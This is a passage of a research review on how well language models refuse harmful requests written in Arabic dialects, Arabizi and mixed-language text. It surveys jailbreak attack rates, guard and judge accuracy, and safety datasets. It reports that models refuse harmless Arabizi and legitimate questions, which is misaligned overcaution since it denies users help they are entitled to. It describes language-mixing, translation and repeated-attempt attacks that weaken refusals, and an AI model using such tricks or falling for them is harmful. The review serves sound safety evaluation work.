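Yoo and colleagues summarise this as 46.7% more successful attacks than in English, but in their results the average rate more than doubles, from 14.2% to 30.4%. The 46.7% figure probably comes from dividing the English average by the mixed average.

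The scoring makes the absolute rates hard to interpret. An answer could count as both a refusal and a successful attack if it contained a refusal phrase and some unsafe detail. GPT-4o used a refusal phrase in 99.2% of its answers to the English prompts, yet the judge counted 13.7% of the answers as successful attacks, so at least nine in ten of those successes included a refusal phrase. It used one in only 54.2% of its answers to the mixed prompts, so more of the harmful answers to those prompts may have complied outright.

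To find out what made the prompts effective, Yoo and colleagues varied the number of languages in them and tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Adding languages led to more harmful answers, even when going from one language to two. But the two-language result pools all 45 possible pairs, of which Arabic with English is only one and most contain no English.

They also compared different mixtures of six languages, scoring each language by how little training data it has. English scored 0, Chinese 1, Arabic 2 and Swahili 3. The higher a mixture's total score, the more often the models gave harmful answers. If Arabic behaves like other languages with a similar amount of training data, it should increase harmful answers less than Swahili or Bengali, but the experiment does not measure Arabic's effect separately.

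The main test used human translations. When a model produced the translations instead, every tested model gave fewer harmful answers, although the drop for Claude 3 Sonnet was negligible. Mistral's rate of harmful answers fell from 43.2% to 35.3%. Yoo and colleagues think that human translators used more slang and indirect expressions, which are harder for models to recognise as harmful. Experiments that rely on machine translation could therefore underestimate the effect of real mixed messages.

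The results show that heavy language mixing could weaken refusals in 2024, but all of the commercial models in this test are now old, and people don't normally write to a chatbot in eight languages at once. The results are weak evidence of how a model would respond to an Egyptian who types one English noun in an Arabic sentence.

### Evidence that English makes little difference

Two benchmarks from 2026 use mixtures closer to ordinary speech, though neither includes Arabic. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested nine models that accept spoken requests. It took 100 harmful prompts in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, mixed the languages in pairs, and used a synthetic voice to read the results aloud. About half the words in each mixture came from each language. When English was one of the pair, the other language supplied the grammar, as Arabic does in a natural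 Arabic–English sentence.

The models gave harmful answers to 16.4% of prompts in a single language, 17.0% of prompts mixed with English, and 20.9% of prompts that mixed languages other than English. Mixing in English made only a tiny difference overall, and the effect varied by model. It raised the rate for Gemma 4 from 24.2% to 29.8%, but lowered it slightly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2.7% to 2.6%.

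Mixtures without English had a clearer effect. GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers more than doubled, from 6.8% in a single language to 16.8%. Misunderstanding cannot explain this, because it should have reduced harmful answers as well as helpful ones, and the models' rate of helping with harmless requests fell from 70.9% in a single language to 55.7% in these mixtures. The size of the increase is uncertain, since the automatic judge's ratings matched people's on only 76.7% of answers in this group, mostly because harmful answers were hard to tell from irrelevant ones.

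If the same pattern holds for Arabic, the mix of Arabic and French that many Moroccans and Algerians use could be riskier than a mix of Arabic and English. Ceccatelli and colleagues tested only European languages and only speech, so their results are a reason to test this in Arabic but don't predict what the test would find.

*TukaBench* tests newer models with written prompts. A model mixed each of 343 harmful prompts in African languages with English, and human annotators corrected the results until they sounded natural. The table gives the share of harmful answers, with the African-language and mixed columns averaged over seven languages.

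| Model | English | African language | African language mixed with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 26.0% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.3% | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 16.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 21.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.8% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 22.2% | 19.8% | 18.9% |

Adding English lowered the average rate of harmful answers in all six models, although it raised the rate for some languages. Four models gave fewer harmful answers to the mixed prompts than to the English ones, and in the other two the rate was less than one point higher. The comparison with English is rough, because the translators changed local details such as place names.

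English fragments helped the models understand the prompts, and the models refused most of the requests they newly understood. Claude Haiku 4.5 misunderstood 29.4% of the African-language prompts and 14.0% of the mixed ones. Its refusals rose from about 41% to 64%, and its harmful answers fell by eight percentage points.

Amharic is the closest case to Arabic in the benchmark, because it also has its own script. Mixing in English reduced misunderstandings more in Amharic than in most of the other languages. On GPT-4o, misunderstandings fell from 43.7% to 26.8%, while harmful answers rose from 17.8% to 19.8%. In the other five models, harmful answers fell by two to six points. However, the judge was least reliable in Amharic. In an audit of the unmixed prompts, its labels matched the human majority on only 57% of answers.

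### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different baselines. Banerjee and colleagues started from English, the language in which models usually refuse most reliably. *TukaBench* started from African languages that the models understood less well, so adding English could only make the prompts easier to understand. Its comparison is closer to the case of a bilingual Arabic speaker, who would probably write in Arabic if not mixing languages. But today's models understand Arabic much better than most of the languages in *TukaBench*, so adding English would improve their understanding less.

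The direction of the mixing probably matters too. According to Sheth and colleagues, English words in a sentence in another language often improve a model's performance, while foreign words in an English sentence tend to lower it. *Minionese* hides the key words of an English sentence by putting them in another language. In a natural Arabic–English message, the English is often the technical term or the main noun, and a model may recognise a dangerous English noun more easily than its Arabic equivalent, which would make refusal more likely. Banerjee and colleagues' results are the main evidence against this idea, since their prompts also put English words into sentences in other languages and two of the three models did much worse.

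Those models are also small, with at most eight billion parameters, while *TukaBench* includes several large commercial ones. In Yoo and colleagues' experiment, larger versions of the same open models understood mixed prompts better and gave fewer harmful answers.

### Natural messages, mixed scripts and mixed dialects

No published refusal test appears to use Arabic–English messages written by bilingual speakers. Researchers have studied such text for other purposes. Hamed and colleagues count 32 papers on identifying the language of each word in code-switched Arabic text and 13 on machine translation, but only two on detecting abusive language, and they do not list refusal as a task. Sheth and colleagues describe safety as underexplored in code-switching research generally.

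A useful test would give a model the same request in English, MSA, a dialect and a natural mix of Arabic and English, then count refusals, harmful answers and misunderstandings separately. It should also include a version in Arabizi with English words, since some people write this way to avoid switching scripts. The English words might help the model identify the topic of an Arabizi message it would otherwise misunderstand. That could turn some misunderstandings into refusals and others into harmful answers, and nothing published so far shows which would be more common.

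Almost no studies in Arabic have separately tested the effect of mixing two scripts in one prompt. Al Ghanim and colleagues came closest by mixing Arabic letters into transliterated prompts, but they also added extra words, so their results don't isolate the effect of mixing scripts. Most prompts that mix Arabic and English also mix scripts, so it's also unclear how much script mixing affected the results of Banerjee and colleagues.

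The evidence on mixing dialects is weaker still. *ArabicDialectSafety* states in its introduction that users can get past safety filters by combining dialects, such as Egyptian and Levantine, and cites Banerjee and colleagues. But Banerjee and colleagues do not test this. They only mix other languages with English, and they treat Arabic as a single language. *ArabicDialectSafety* gives each of its own prompts one dialect label and does not test mixed dialects. Abdelnasser and colleagues do not test them either.

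Mixing varieties of Arabic in one prompt might help it get past safety refusals, but no experiment supports this. Arabic speakers routinely switch between MSA and their own dialect, and Hamed and colleagues note that these are harder for software to tell apart than pairs such as Spanish and English because they share so many words. A filter that identifies the dialect and then applies a matching set of rules could make mistakes on such text. But a chat model can understand a request without identifying its dialect, and Egyptian and Levantine prompts each had only modest effects on most of the models that Abdelnasser and colleagues tested. To be a dependable bypass, mixing varieties would have to create a new difficulty of its own.

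## How far the measured rates can be trusted

An attack success rate depends on who or what judges the answers to be harmful. Human judgment is the usual standard, but most researchers use software, either a guard model or a general chat model given written grading instructions. Compared with human labels, some automatic judges miss most harmful Arabic answers, and others label harmless answers unsafe.

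Human raters don't fully agree with each other either. Abdelnasser and colleagues had two experts label 1,440 answers from their three Arabic models, and a third person settled the disagreements. The experts agreed on 85.8% of answers when choosing between two safety labels and on 78.1% when choosing among three.

Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the rest, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa as well:

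kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts' kappa was 0.71 for the two safety labels. They agreed on which variety of Arabic an answer was in 98.1% of the time, but kappa was only 0.42 because nearly all the answers were in MSA. Two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 97% of the time.

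### Guards compared with human readers

The 1,440 answers covered 12 groups of prompts (the 11 named kinds of harm and the mixed group), with 20 answers per group in MSA and in each of the five dialects. Abdelnasser and colleagues drew about half of the sample from answers that at least one guard had flagged, so that it would contain enough harmful ones. Human annotators labelled 610 of the answers unsafe.

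| Guard | Labels that matched the human label | Unsafe answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| Majority of the three guards | 67.8% | 28.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.3% | 23.4% |
| PolyGuard | 59.0% | 6.7% |
| Labelling every answer safe | 57.6% | 0% |

PolyGuard's accuracy of 59.0% is barely better than labelling everything safe would achieve, and it missed 93% of the unsafe answers. Combining the guards did not help, because two weak guards can outvote a good one. Part of the gap between the guards may come from different definitions of unsafe, since answers that Qwen3Guard labelled "controversial" counted as unsafe here, while the other two guards must label a borderline answer either safe or unsafe.

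FanarGuard, an Arabic guard that reads the prompt and the answer together, was 84.2% accurate on 120 of the answers, but it caught only 7 of the 24 unsafe ones. Labelling all 120 safe would have been 80.0% accurate. General-purpose Arabic models did poorly as judges too. When they labelled answers as refusal, safe, controversial or unsafe, Karnak 1 matched the human label 59.3% of the time, ALLaM 2 51.3% and Fanar 2 47.0%. Fanar 2 matched the human label on 65.6% of Karnak's answers but only 38.3% of its own.

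Qwen3Guard was clearly the best choice, and the main SalamahBench results rely on it, but it still made errors. Of the roughly 696 answers it flagged in the sample, about 153 were safe according to the human labels. Of the 744 it passed, about 67 (9%) were unsafe.

Those misses matter more in the full benchmark, where the guard passed a much larger share of the answers and flagged only about 11% across the three models. If its error rates in the sample hold for the rest, about 15% of all answers were unsafe, and the guard flagged only between half and two thirds of those. The 89.0% in the table is higher because flagged answers made up a larger share of the sample.

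Qwen3Guard is less reliable at identifying refusals than at labelling safety. It matched the human label on whether an answer was a refusal 72.6% of the time. The experts' agreement figures imply that about 83% of the answers fell into the same class, so giving every answer the more common label would have been more accurate. The benchmark's refusal rates, such as the 80% for ALLaM 2, are therefore only rough estimates.

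### How the choice of guard changes the results

The three guards also disagree about which model is safest. These are the shares of answers they flagged across MSA and the five dialects:

| Guard | ALLaM 2 | Fanar 2 | Karnak 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4.4% | 9.2% | 19.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 8.8% |
| PolyGuard | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

PolyGuard completely reverses the order. A researcher who used it alone would report Karnak 1 as the safest of the three models, although the better guard flagged nearly a fifth of that model's answers. The human labels give good reason to ignore PolyGuard's ranking, but without them the table would not show which guard was more accurate.

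Closely matched models can more easily switch rank from one classifier to another. Qwen3Guard flagged 5.6% of the MSA answers from each of Fanar 1 and Falcon H1R, another model with Arabic support. Llama Guard 4 flagged 1.6% of Fanar's answers and 1.3% of Falcon's, while PolyGuard flagged 1.8% of Fanar's and 2.2% of Falcon's.

Conclusions about dialect can also reverse depending on which classifier judges the answers. For Qwen 3.8, Moroccan had the highest rate of flagged answers among the six varieties according to Llama Guard 4 (3.0%) and the lowest according to PolyGuard (0.5%).

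### Could misread dialect explain the measured shifts?

A guard that makes mistakes at the same rate in MSA and in dialect will not create a difference between them. It will make a real difference look smaller:

measured shift = (share of harmful answers caught − share of harmless answers flagged) × true shift

Suppose a guard catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If the true rate of harmful answers rises from 10% in MSA to 14% in a dialect, the measured rate rises from 12.5% to 15.5%, an increase of 3 points instead of 4.

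Comparisons between varieties of Arabic can mislead if the guard is less accurate in one than in another. If it wrongly flagged more harmless answers in Lebanese than in MSA, a model could appear less safe in Lebanese even if its answers were equally safe in both. This worry is realistic because in *ArabicDialectSafety*, a classifier trained on the benchmark's own prompts was 98% accurate on MSA prompts and 87% accurate on Moroccan ones.

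In SalamahBench, however, 98.5% of the sampled answers from the three Arabic models were in MSA, whatever the variety of the prompt. Qwen3Guard therefore rarely had to process dialect, so misreadings of dialect are unlikely to explain these models' Dialect Shifts.

The main exception is ALLaM 2 in Moroccan. Of the 22 answers in dialect, 15 were Moroccan, and 13 of those came from ALLaM. Moroccan was also the only dialect in which ALLaM's answers were flagged more often on average than in MSA, so a misreading could have contributed to that rise, which was small and statistically uncertain.

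Abdelnasser and colleagues report the guards' accuracy by kind of harm but not by dialect. The sample has 240 labelled answers for each variety, enough for at least a rough comparison. That comparison would test whether answers to dialect prompts are harder to judge, for example because the model only partly understood the request and replied vaguely.

The figures for each kind of harm support the benchmark's largest changes. In the sample, 57 of Qwen3Guard's 60 flags for intellectual property were correct, as were 55 of 60 for indiscriminate weapons. But only 29 of 60 were correct for child sexual exploitation, so small changes in that category mean little.

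None of this covers models that reply in dialect. Abdelnasser and colleagues expect newer Arabic models to do so more often, and they say the guards' reliability on such replies has not been studied.

### A judge that missed harm and a judge that saw too much

The low rates of unsafe answers in *ArabicDialectSafety* come from a single judge, GPT-5.2, which agreed with a human annotator on 77.7% of 242 answers. Kappa was 0.44, which is only moderate agreement. Because the judge tended to miss harm, the researchers call their rates conservative.

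The published numbers give some idea of how conservative the judge, GPT-5.2, was. It and the human checker agreed on 77.7% of the 242 answers checked and disagreed on the other 54. GPT-5.2 flagged only 60 of the 3,500 answers in the whole experiment, so it flagged at most 60 of the 242. Given that limit, a kappa of 0.44 implies that the person marked as unsafe between about 30 and 54 answers that GPT-5.2 had passed. That is roughly a fifth of the passed answers in the check.

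If those answers were typical, the true unsafe rates would average about 20%, but the sample may well be unrepresentative. A random draw of 242 would have contained about four flagged answers, and this sample must have contained more than 30. The researchers therefore did not draw it purely at random, and they may also have favoured borderline answers among those the judge had passed. One person's labels are also a weak basis for estimating the rates. Still, the true rates could be several times higher than the published ones, so the published rates are not good evidence that dialect prompts are nearly harmless.

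The developers of Jais 2, a family of Arabic models, repeated an evaluation on an Arabic benchmark of about 5,800 prompts by Ashraf and colleagues, with GPT-4o as the judge, as in the original work. They then read a random sample of the answers themselves and found that many of those labelled unsafe were harmless. *Jais 2* (2026) concludes that a high rate of false positives affected the original finding that models are much more vulnerable in Arabic than in English.

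The team traced the problem to one grading question for the benchmark's regional prompts, which cover subjects such as governance, repression and territorial disputes. The question asked whether the model had refused, so a careful, balanced answer counted against the model. The team reworded the question to also pass unbiased answers that attacked no one, and replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.

It is unclear how much changing the question and the judge affected the scores. The team gives no false-positive rate, and it made both changes at once, so we can't separate their effects. It was also about to grade its own models with the new rules. But the original question was plainly a poor test of harm.

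Some of the remaining questions are also odd, such as whether an answer about a regional dispute confirms "the country's narrative". An answer could fail that test without helping anyone hurt another person, and a neutral historical account might often fail it. Abdelnasser and colleagues drew prompts from the same benchmark but classed its political topics as non-harmful. Two Arabic safety scores can therefore differ because one partly measures how tactfully a model handles politics, rather than only whether it helps with crime.

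### Why rates from different papers cannot be ranked

These are the headline rates from five of the studies discussed so far:

| Study | Who judged | What counted as a success | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ifebi and colleagues | A guard model | Any fluent answer not labelled a refusal | 84% (Aya Expanse, Latin letters) |
| Abdelnasser and colleagues | Qwen3Guard | Unsafe or controversial answers | 4.4% to 19.8% (three Arabic models, MSA and dialects) |
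| Al Ghanim and colleagues | Human readers | Clearly harmful answers | 3.46% (GPT-4, Arabizi with numerals) |
| *ArabicDialectSafety* | GPT-5.2 | Unsafe answers | 0.2% to 4.6% (seven models, MSA and dialects) |
| Bin Safi | A second model | Specific, usable harmful content | 0.75% (average of ten models, Arabizi) |

The studies differ in their models, prompts, judges and definitions of success, and the difference in definition alone can produce a twentyfold gap in the measured rates. The rates therefore don't establish that Latin letters are about twenty times as dangerous on Aya as on GPT-4.

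Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* by scoring the same attacks in three ways. They ran eight published attacks on three small open models, using 50 AdvBench requests. One attack translated each request into four languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and kept the best of the four answers.

The simplest scoring method counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. By that standard, translation succeeded in 96.0% of cases and was the best of the eight attacks. An older classifier put it at 62.7%. The third method used a general model, Qwen3-30B, to rate how specific and how convincing each answer was, from 1 to 5:

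score = 0 if the model refused, otherwise (specific + convincing − 2) ÷ 8

An answer needed a score above 0.5 to count as a success. A fluent but vague reply, rated 2 for specificity and 4 for conviction, scores exactly 0.5 and fails. By this standard, translation succeeded in 2.7% of cases, the lowest rate of the eight methods.

The researchers then read the 50 answers that the classifier had selected from one of the models, Vicuna. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. GPT-4 did the same with many romanised Arabic prompts in 2024.

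The third method is not always stricter than the others. For an attack that wraps the request in a fictional story, the classifier found no successes, while Qwen3-30B scored 37.3% of attempts as successful. Nobody has systematically checked Qwen3-30B's scores against human labels either, so the experiment shows how much the scoring methods differ but not which is right.

The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt at a request has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is:

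1 − (1 − p)^K

Results from a study that sends each Arabizi prompt once cannot be compared with results from one that keeps the best of several tries. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts will succeed at least once about 60% of the time. In one comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that repeatedly reworded the request led a rival by 32 percentage points. After they changed how many attempts each attack had and how the rewording search was organised, it trailed by 50 points.

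Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, make a related argument about attacks that come in many versions. Papers often report only the version that worked best. In one of their tests, the best version of an attack succeeded on 69% of requests, the average over nine versions was 39.7%, and 88% of requests fell to at least one version. All three figures are correct, but they answer different questions. Maple and colleagues propose reporting them together, along with a measure of how unrepresentative the best result is:

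variant sensitivity = (best rate − average rate) ÷ best rate

In this case, the value is (69 − 39.7) ÷ 69, or 0.42. A value near 0 means all versions work about equally well, and a value near 1 means the headline figure comes from a rare exception.

This kind of reporting suits informal Arabic because one sentence can have many spellings and several dialect versions. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3.46%, 10.19% and 12.12% of prompts in the three Latin-letter forms tested in 2024. The average is 8.6% and the variant sensitivity is 0.29. For a user willing to try all three forms, the relevant figure is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one. This share is between 12.1% and 25.8%, but it cannot be calculated exactly from the published totals because it depends on how often the forms succeeded on the same requests.

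### What a sound test needs

A test of whether dialect or Arabizi weakens refusals should give the model the same requests in MSA and in the other form. It should also include a second MSA wording of each request, to show how many answers change from rewording alone.

Native speakers should write the prompts, but this is hard to combine with pairing, and neither SalamahBench nor *ArabicDialectSafety* does both. One solution would be to describe each request neutrally and have speakers of every dialect write it as they would type it. Arabizi would need several writers because spellings vary so much. The MSA version should come from the same description, so that no version is a translation of another.

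Evaluators should separately count refusals, harmful answers, misunderstandings and responses that only translate the prompt. They should also test harmless prompts in the same forms, to identify models that refuse too much.

The judge that scores the answers, whether a person or a model, needs checking against human labels in each form and dialect tested. The check should report how many harmful answers the judge catches and how many harmless ones it flags, because PolyGuard's failure barely showed in overall accuracy. It should also include a random sample of the answers the judge passed, because any harmful answers it missed will be among them. If models start to reply in dialect or Arabizi, the judge needs checking on those replies too.

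The test also has to be large enough to detect a difference. In a paired comparison, at least six requests must change result for the difference to be statistically significant, even if they all change in the same direction, because five out of five changes would go the same way by chance about 6% of the time. For ALLaM 2, 17 of the 55 combinations of harm and dialect in SalamahBench fell below that minimum, despite the benchmark's 8,270 requests. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts will give about one in a test of 100 prompts, which is too few to compare dialects.

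The test should cover several models, including current commercial ones, with the same settings and number of attempts for each. Dialect affected Karnak 1 and ALLaM 2 so differently that testing only one would have given the wrong impression of the other.

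## Why developers rarely train on these forms

Most public safety data in Arabic is in MSA. A few datasets cover dialects, but Arabizi is almost absent. Developers of Arabic models have begun to train on dialect and Latin-letter text, mainly to make the models more fluent. Few describe safety examples in either form. Some reasons for this gap are well documented, such as the habit of translating English safety data into MSA, while others are plausible guesses.

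### Arabic safety datasets

*AraTrust* (Alghamdi, Masoud and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 522 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as privacy, ethics and illegal activities. A model that picks the right option might still answer a harmful request, so the questions are a poor measure of refusals.

The *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2025), by Ashraf and colleagues, has 5,799 questions. About 2,700 are translations from Chinese, made by way of English, with Arab names and events in place of Chinese ones. Native speakers wrote the rest, on sensitive regional topics.

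For *AraSafe*, Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly (2025) instead paid 110 Arabic speakers to write their own prompts to a chat model. Two experts labelled about 12,000 of these prompts as safe or as one of eight kinds of harm. GPT-4o generated another 12,264 harmful prompts for training classifiers.

Abdelnasser and colleagues drew on these last two collections and the Arabic parts of three multilingual ones, X-Safety, LinguaSafe and RTP-LX, for SalamahBench. The table also includes the two dialect benchmarks from 2026.

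| Dataset | Arabic prompts | Origin | Variety of Arabic | Dialect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraTrust | 522 | Exams and human writers | MSA | None |
| Arabic safeguard dataset | 5,799 | Chinese questions translated via English, plus regional questions by native speakers | Mainly MSA | None |
| AraSafe | 12,141 human, 12,264 synthetic | Arabic speakers and GPT-4o | 84% to 90% MSA in the human part | Automatic estimate |
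| X-Safety | 2,800 | English, machine-translated and corrected by professionals | MSA | None |
| LinguaSafe | 4,030 | Mostly English, machine-translated, refined by a model and checked by people | Not stated | None |
| RTP-LX | 1,050 | Mostly English, adapted by native speakers | Egyptian, Levantine and Saudi | Missing for 1,000 prompts |
| *ArabicDialectSafety* | 24,051 | Native speakers | 48% MSA, the rest in five dialects | Manual, by country |
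| SalamahBench | 49,620 | Machine translation from MSA | MSA and five dialects | One per version |

Abdelnasser and colleagues do not mention any Arabic in Latin letters in the older collections, and neither 2026 benchmark lists Arabizi among its varieties. Mixed Arabic and English is almost as scarce. The AraSafe writers could use English when they wanted, but Mubarak and colleagues do not count how often they did. *ArabicDialectSafety* warns that its prompts may not capture code-switching.

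RTP-LX is one of the few datasets that include dialect, but most of its prompts are fragments of toxic conversation for a model to continue. They test whether the model continues the abuse rather than whether it refuses to help with a crime.

Accounts differ on whether the safeguard dataset covers Arabic dialects. *Testing LLMs safety in Arabic from two perspectives*, an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, says the dataset considers the diversity of Arabic dialects. But Mubarak and colleagues class it as Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), and Abdelnasser and colleagues found no dialect labels on its prompts.

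The two 2026 benchmarks also disagree about AraSafe. Abdelnasser and colleagues state that it has no variety labels, while *ArabicDialectSafety* says it has automatic regional labels. The original paper explains the disagreement. Mubarak and colleagues ran a dialect identification tool over the prompts and published the totals: 84% MSA, 5% Gulf, 5% Levantine, 4% North African and 3% Nile Valley. These percentages are estimates. The experts labelled the prompts only for harmfulness, and no person checked the dialect of every prompt.

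The estimate is doubtful. When the researchers checked 500 prompts by hand, they classed about 90% as MSA, so the tool probably mistook some MSA for dialect. It also labelled more prompts as Gulf (582) than as any other regional dialect, although the 110 writers included only one Saudi and one Yemeni. Egyptians and Sudanese made up 82 of the writers, but the tool labelled just 305 prompts as Nile Valley.

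Only about 1,250 of AraSafe's human-written prompts are harmful. If a tenth of those are in dialect, there are roughly 125 across all Arabic dialects, too few to train or test a model on any one dialect.

Dialect text labelled for insults and hate speech is easier to find than dialect data for training refusals. *AraTox* (Alshargi, 2026) provides toxicity labels for Gulf, Levantine, Nile Basin, North African and Yemeni Arabic, as well as MSA. Such data can teach a model to recognise abuse, but to teach it when to refuse, developers need harmful and harmless requests in dialect, each with a suitable answer.

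### What Arabic models learn from

The first Jais models learned their safety behaviour from a set of risky questions called Do-Not-Answer, according to the *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation*. For *Jais 2*, the team generated 116,000 new question-and-answer pairs, about 50,000 on general risks and 66,000 on regional ones such as territorial disputes, elections and historical conflicts. The team does not specify which dialects or scripts these pairs use.

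The Jais team also gathered 30 public datasets of offensive language, several of them in dialect, and turned them into 136,393 training examples. Each pairs a sentence with the question of whether it is offensive and why. A model instructed to use MSA wrote the answers. Jais 2 was therefore trained on abusive text in dialect, but learned to discuss it in formal Arabic.

Jais 2's general training was broader, with two large instruction sets, one Moroccan and one Egyptian, that include both Arabic script and Arabizi. The Moroccan set has a "safe response" task based on local social media posts, so the model probably saw some safety examples in dialect. The team does not report how many there were or which script they used.

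Dialect was a small part of the model's pretraining data. The team's hand-picked dialect text came to about 600 million tokens, or 0.1% of the 624 billion Arabic tokens, though the web text in the remainder must contain more.

Less is public about the other Arabic models. Abdelnasser and colleagues say the published training of Fanar and ALLaM aims more at cultural and linguistic fit than at particular harms. They say most Arabic models, including Falcon and Karnak, often inherit their safety behaviour from multilingual or English-centred data. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), however, devotes a section to safety alignment and to FanarGuard, the project's own guard model. QCRI, the Qatari institute behind Fanar, cautions on the FanarGuard dataset page that the data does not represent all Arabic-speaking communities.

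The clearest exception is *Nile-Chat* (Shang, Abdine and colleagues, 2025), a family of Egyptian models designed to treat Arabic script and Arabizi as equally normal ways to write Egyptian. Roughly a quarter of the data at every training stage was Latin-letter text, including in the preference training meant to improve safety.

People wrote little of this Arabizi. Most of the raw Egyptian text the developers collected was in Arabic script, so they had Claude convert part of it to Latin letters, which produced 255 million words. For the instruction stage, they had Claude translate English collections that include safety examples into Egyptian, then converted a selection of chat-style examples to Latin letters. They do not report how many of the converted examples concern safety.

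Human testers found that the resulting model often refused legitimate questions, so the researchers used half of the safety examples to train it to prefer the original answers over its own. Their benchmarks measure skills such as comprehension, translation and transliteration, so it is still unknown whether Nile-Chat refuses harmful requests in Arabizi more reliably than other models. This would be easy to test because the models and data are public.

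### Reasons for the gap

Translation is the best-documented cause. The largest collections of safety examples are in English, and translation systems normally translate them into MSA. Zbib and colleagues got their harmful training prompts this way, and X-Safety and most of LinguaSafe began with Google Translate.

Developers used to be limited by software that handled dialect badly, but this is much less of a problem now. Shang and colleagues translated directly into Egyptian Arabic in 2025, and Abdelnasser and colleagues produced text in five dialects in 2026. A developer can now get usable dialect text from a commercial model, although native speakers still need to check it.

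Labour costs are harder to reduce. For *ArabicDialectSafety*, the researchers hired two annotators for each kind of harm, organised them into four regional teams and trained them over two sessions. The teams then wrote prompts for six weeks, and about 11% of the examples needed discussion or a decision from a team leader. The benchmark still has no Gulf, Yemeni, Sudanese, Tunisian or Libyan prompts.

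Recruiting people from many countries does not guarantee that they will write in dialect either. Mubarak and colleagues told their writers to use MSA, their own dialect and English where appropriate, but received mostly MSA. A developer who wants dialect has to ask for it specifically.

Refusals by translation models are a documented but small problem. SalamahBench had 157 initial refusals among 41,350 dialect translations (0.4%), and nearly all were later resolved. The Arabic part of PolyGuardPrompts, an older test set, lacks the prompts that its translation model refused to translate. A developer who doesn't check for refusals could lose the most harmful training examples this way without noticing.

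It is also well documented that Arabizi has no fixed spelling, but the claim that this deters developers is an inference. Varied spelling makes examples harder to collect and check, and examples in one spelling may not prepare a model for another. Shang and colleagues trained on Arabizi anyway, using Claude's conversions, but a model trained this way mostly learns one converter's spelling habits.

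Language filters are a more speculative explanation. Developers use software to sort web text by language, and a filter built for Arabic script could label *3ayez* as another language and discard it. Shang and colleagues ran such a filter on several sources to remove text that was not Egyptian, and their raw collection contained little Arabizi. But much of that collection was transcribed speech, which may never have contained any. The Jais team lists "script unification" among the cleaning steps for its dialect translation data, and this step could also remove or convert Latin-letter text.

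The limits of guard models may be another reason. Developers can use guards to sort training examples and to check whether training worked, and both tasks are harder if the guard handles the text badly. Llama Guard 3 does not officially support Arabic. PolyGuard was trained on machine translations into 17 languages, so its Arabic training data is probably close to MSA. No developer cites these limits as a reason for leaving out dialect or Arabizi.

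Benchmarks may matter more than any of these technical obstacles. The Jais team based the categories of its safety data on the Arabic safeguard dataset, then tested the model on the same dataset. That dataset has detailed categories for politics but none for ways of writing. Training a model to score better on it will make the model careful about regional disputes, whether or not it refuses harmful requests in Moroccan Arabic. The link between the benchmark and the training data is documented, but the effect on dialect coverage is an inference.

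Developers also seem to regard MSA as the proper language for an answer. *AL-QASIDA* (2025), an evaluation of nine models in eight dialect varieties, found that models understand dialect better than they produce it, because they tend not to write it. Its analysis suggests that post-training contributes to this bias. Jais 2's instruction to explain offensive dialect in MSA is an example. If developers mostly want answers in MSA, they have less reason to collect conversations in anything else.

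### How much priority these forms deserve

A developer with a limited budget could reasonably put other work first. *ArabicDialectSafety* found low rates of harmful answers to plain requests in dialect, and Bin Safi found low rates for Arabizi, although the dialect rates are probably underestimates.

Refusals in MSA also still need work. Most of the seven models that Abed and colleagues attacked in MSA failed on half of the unsafe prompts. Direct and disguised requests were among the most effective attacks, so a developer might prevent more harm by fixing refusals in MSA first.

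Developers have the least reason to train on scholarly transliteration, because so few people chat in it that the training would help hardly any ordinary users. An attacker could still produce it with a simple letter-for-letter program, and if developers trained on one such scheme, the attacker could invent another.

The most serious argument for caution is that safety training can make models refuse harmless messages. After Zbib and colleagues gave Llama 3 extra safety training in MSA, its refusal rate rose by 4.8 percentage points for harmful Arabizi and by 7.5 points, to 57.1%, for harmless Arabizi. Llama had mostly become more likely to refuse Arabizi of any kind, and was no better at telling harmful messages from harmless ones.

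Badly balanced dialect data could have the same effect. In *ArabicDialectSafety*, 91% of the Egyptian prompts are unsafe, and all 203 harmless ones concern adult content. If a developer used this set to train a chat model to refuse unsafe prompts, the training data would include no harmless Egyptian questions about self-harm or harassment. The model might learn to treat Egyptian wording on those subjects as a warning sign, and then refuse someone asking how to help a suicidal friend. The researchers designed the set as a benchmark and acknowledge the imbalance.

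The argument for training on dialect and Arabizi even so is that many people normally write this way. The Jais team says it trains on dialect because most Arabic speakers understand MSA but prefer to interact in their own variety. Someone who asks about self-harm in Moroccan Arabic is probably not trying to get past a filter, and should get the same careful answer as someone who asks in MSA.

Llama 3 refused many harmless Arabizi prompts despite having no known safety training in Arabizi, so leaving the form out of training does not protect the people who use it from excessive refusals. The model may also help with harmful requests written in Arabizi. The risk of excessive refusals is a good reason to include plenty of harmless Arabizi examples in safety training, rather than to leave Arabizi out.

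How much this matters depends on how many people write to chat models in these forms, and nobody has published a good estimate. AraSafe comes closest, reporting that about 10% of the checked prompts were outside MSA. But all 110 of its writers had university degrees and wrote for a paid research project, often on set topics such as science and history. People who write to a chatbot privately, or who had less schooling in MSA, may well use more dialect.

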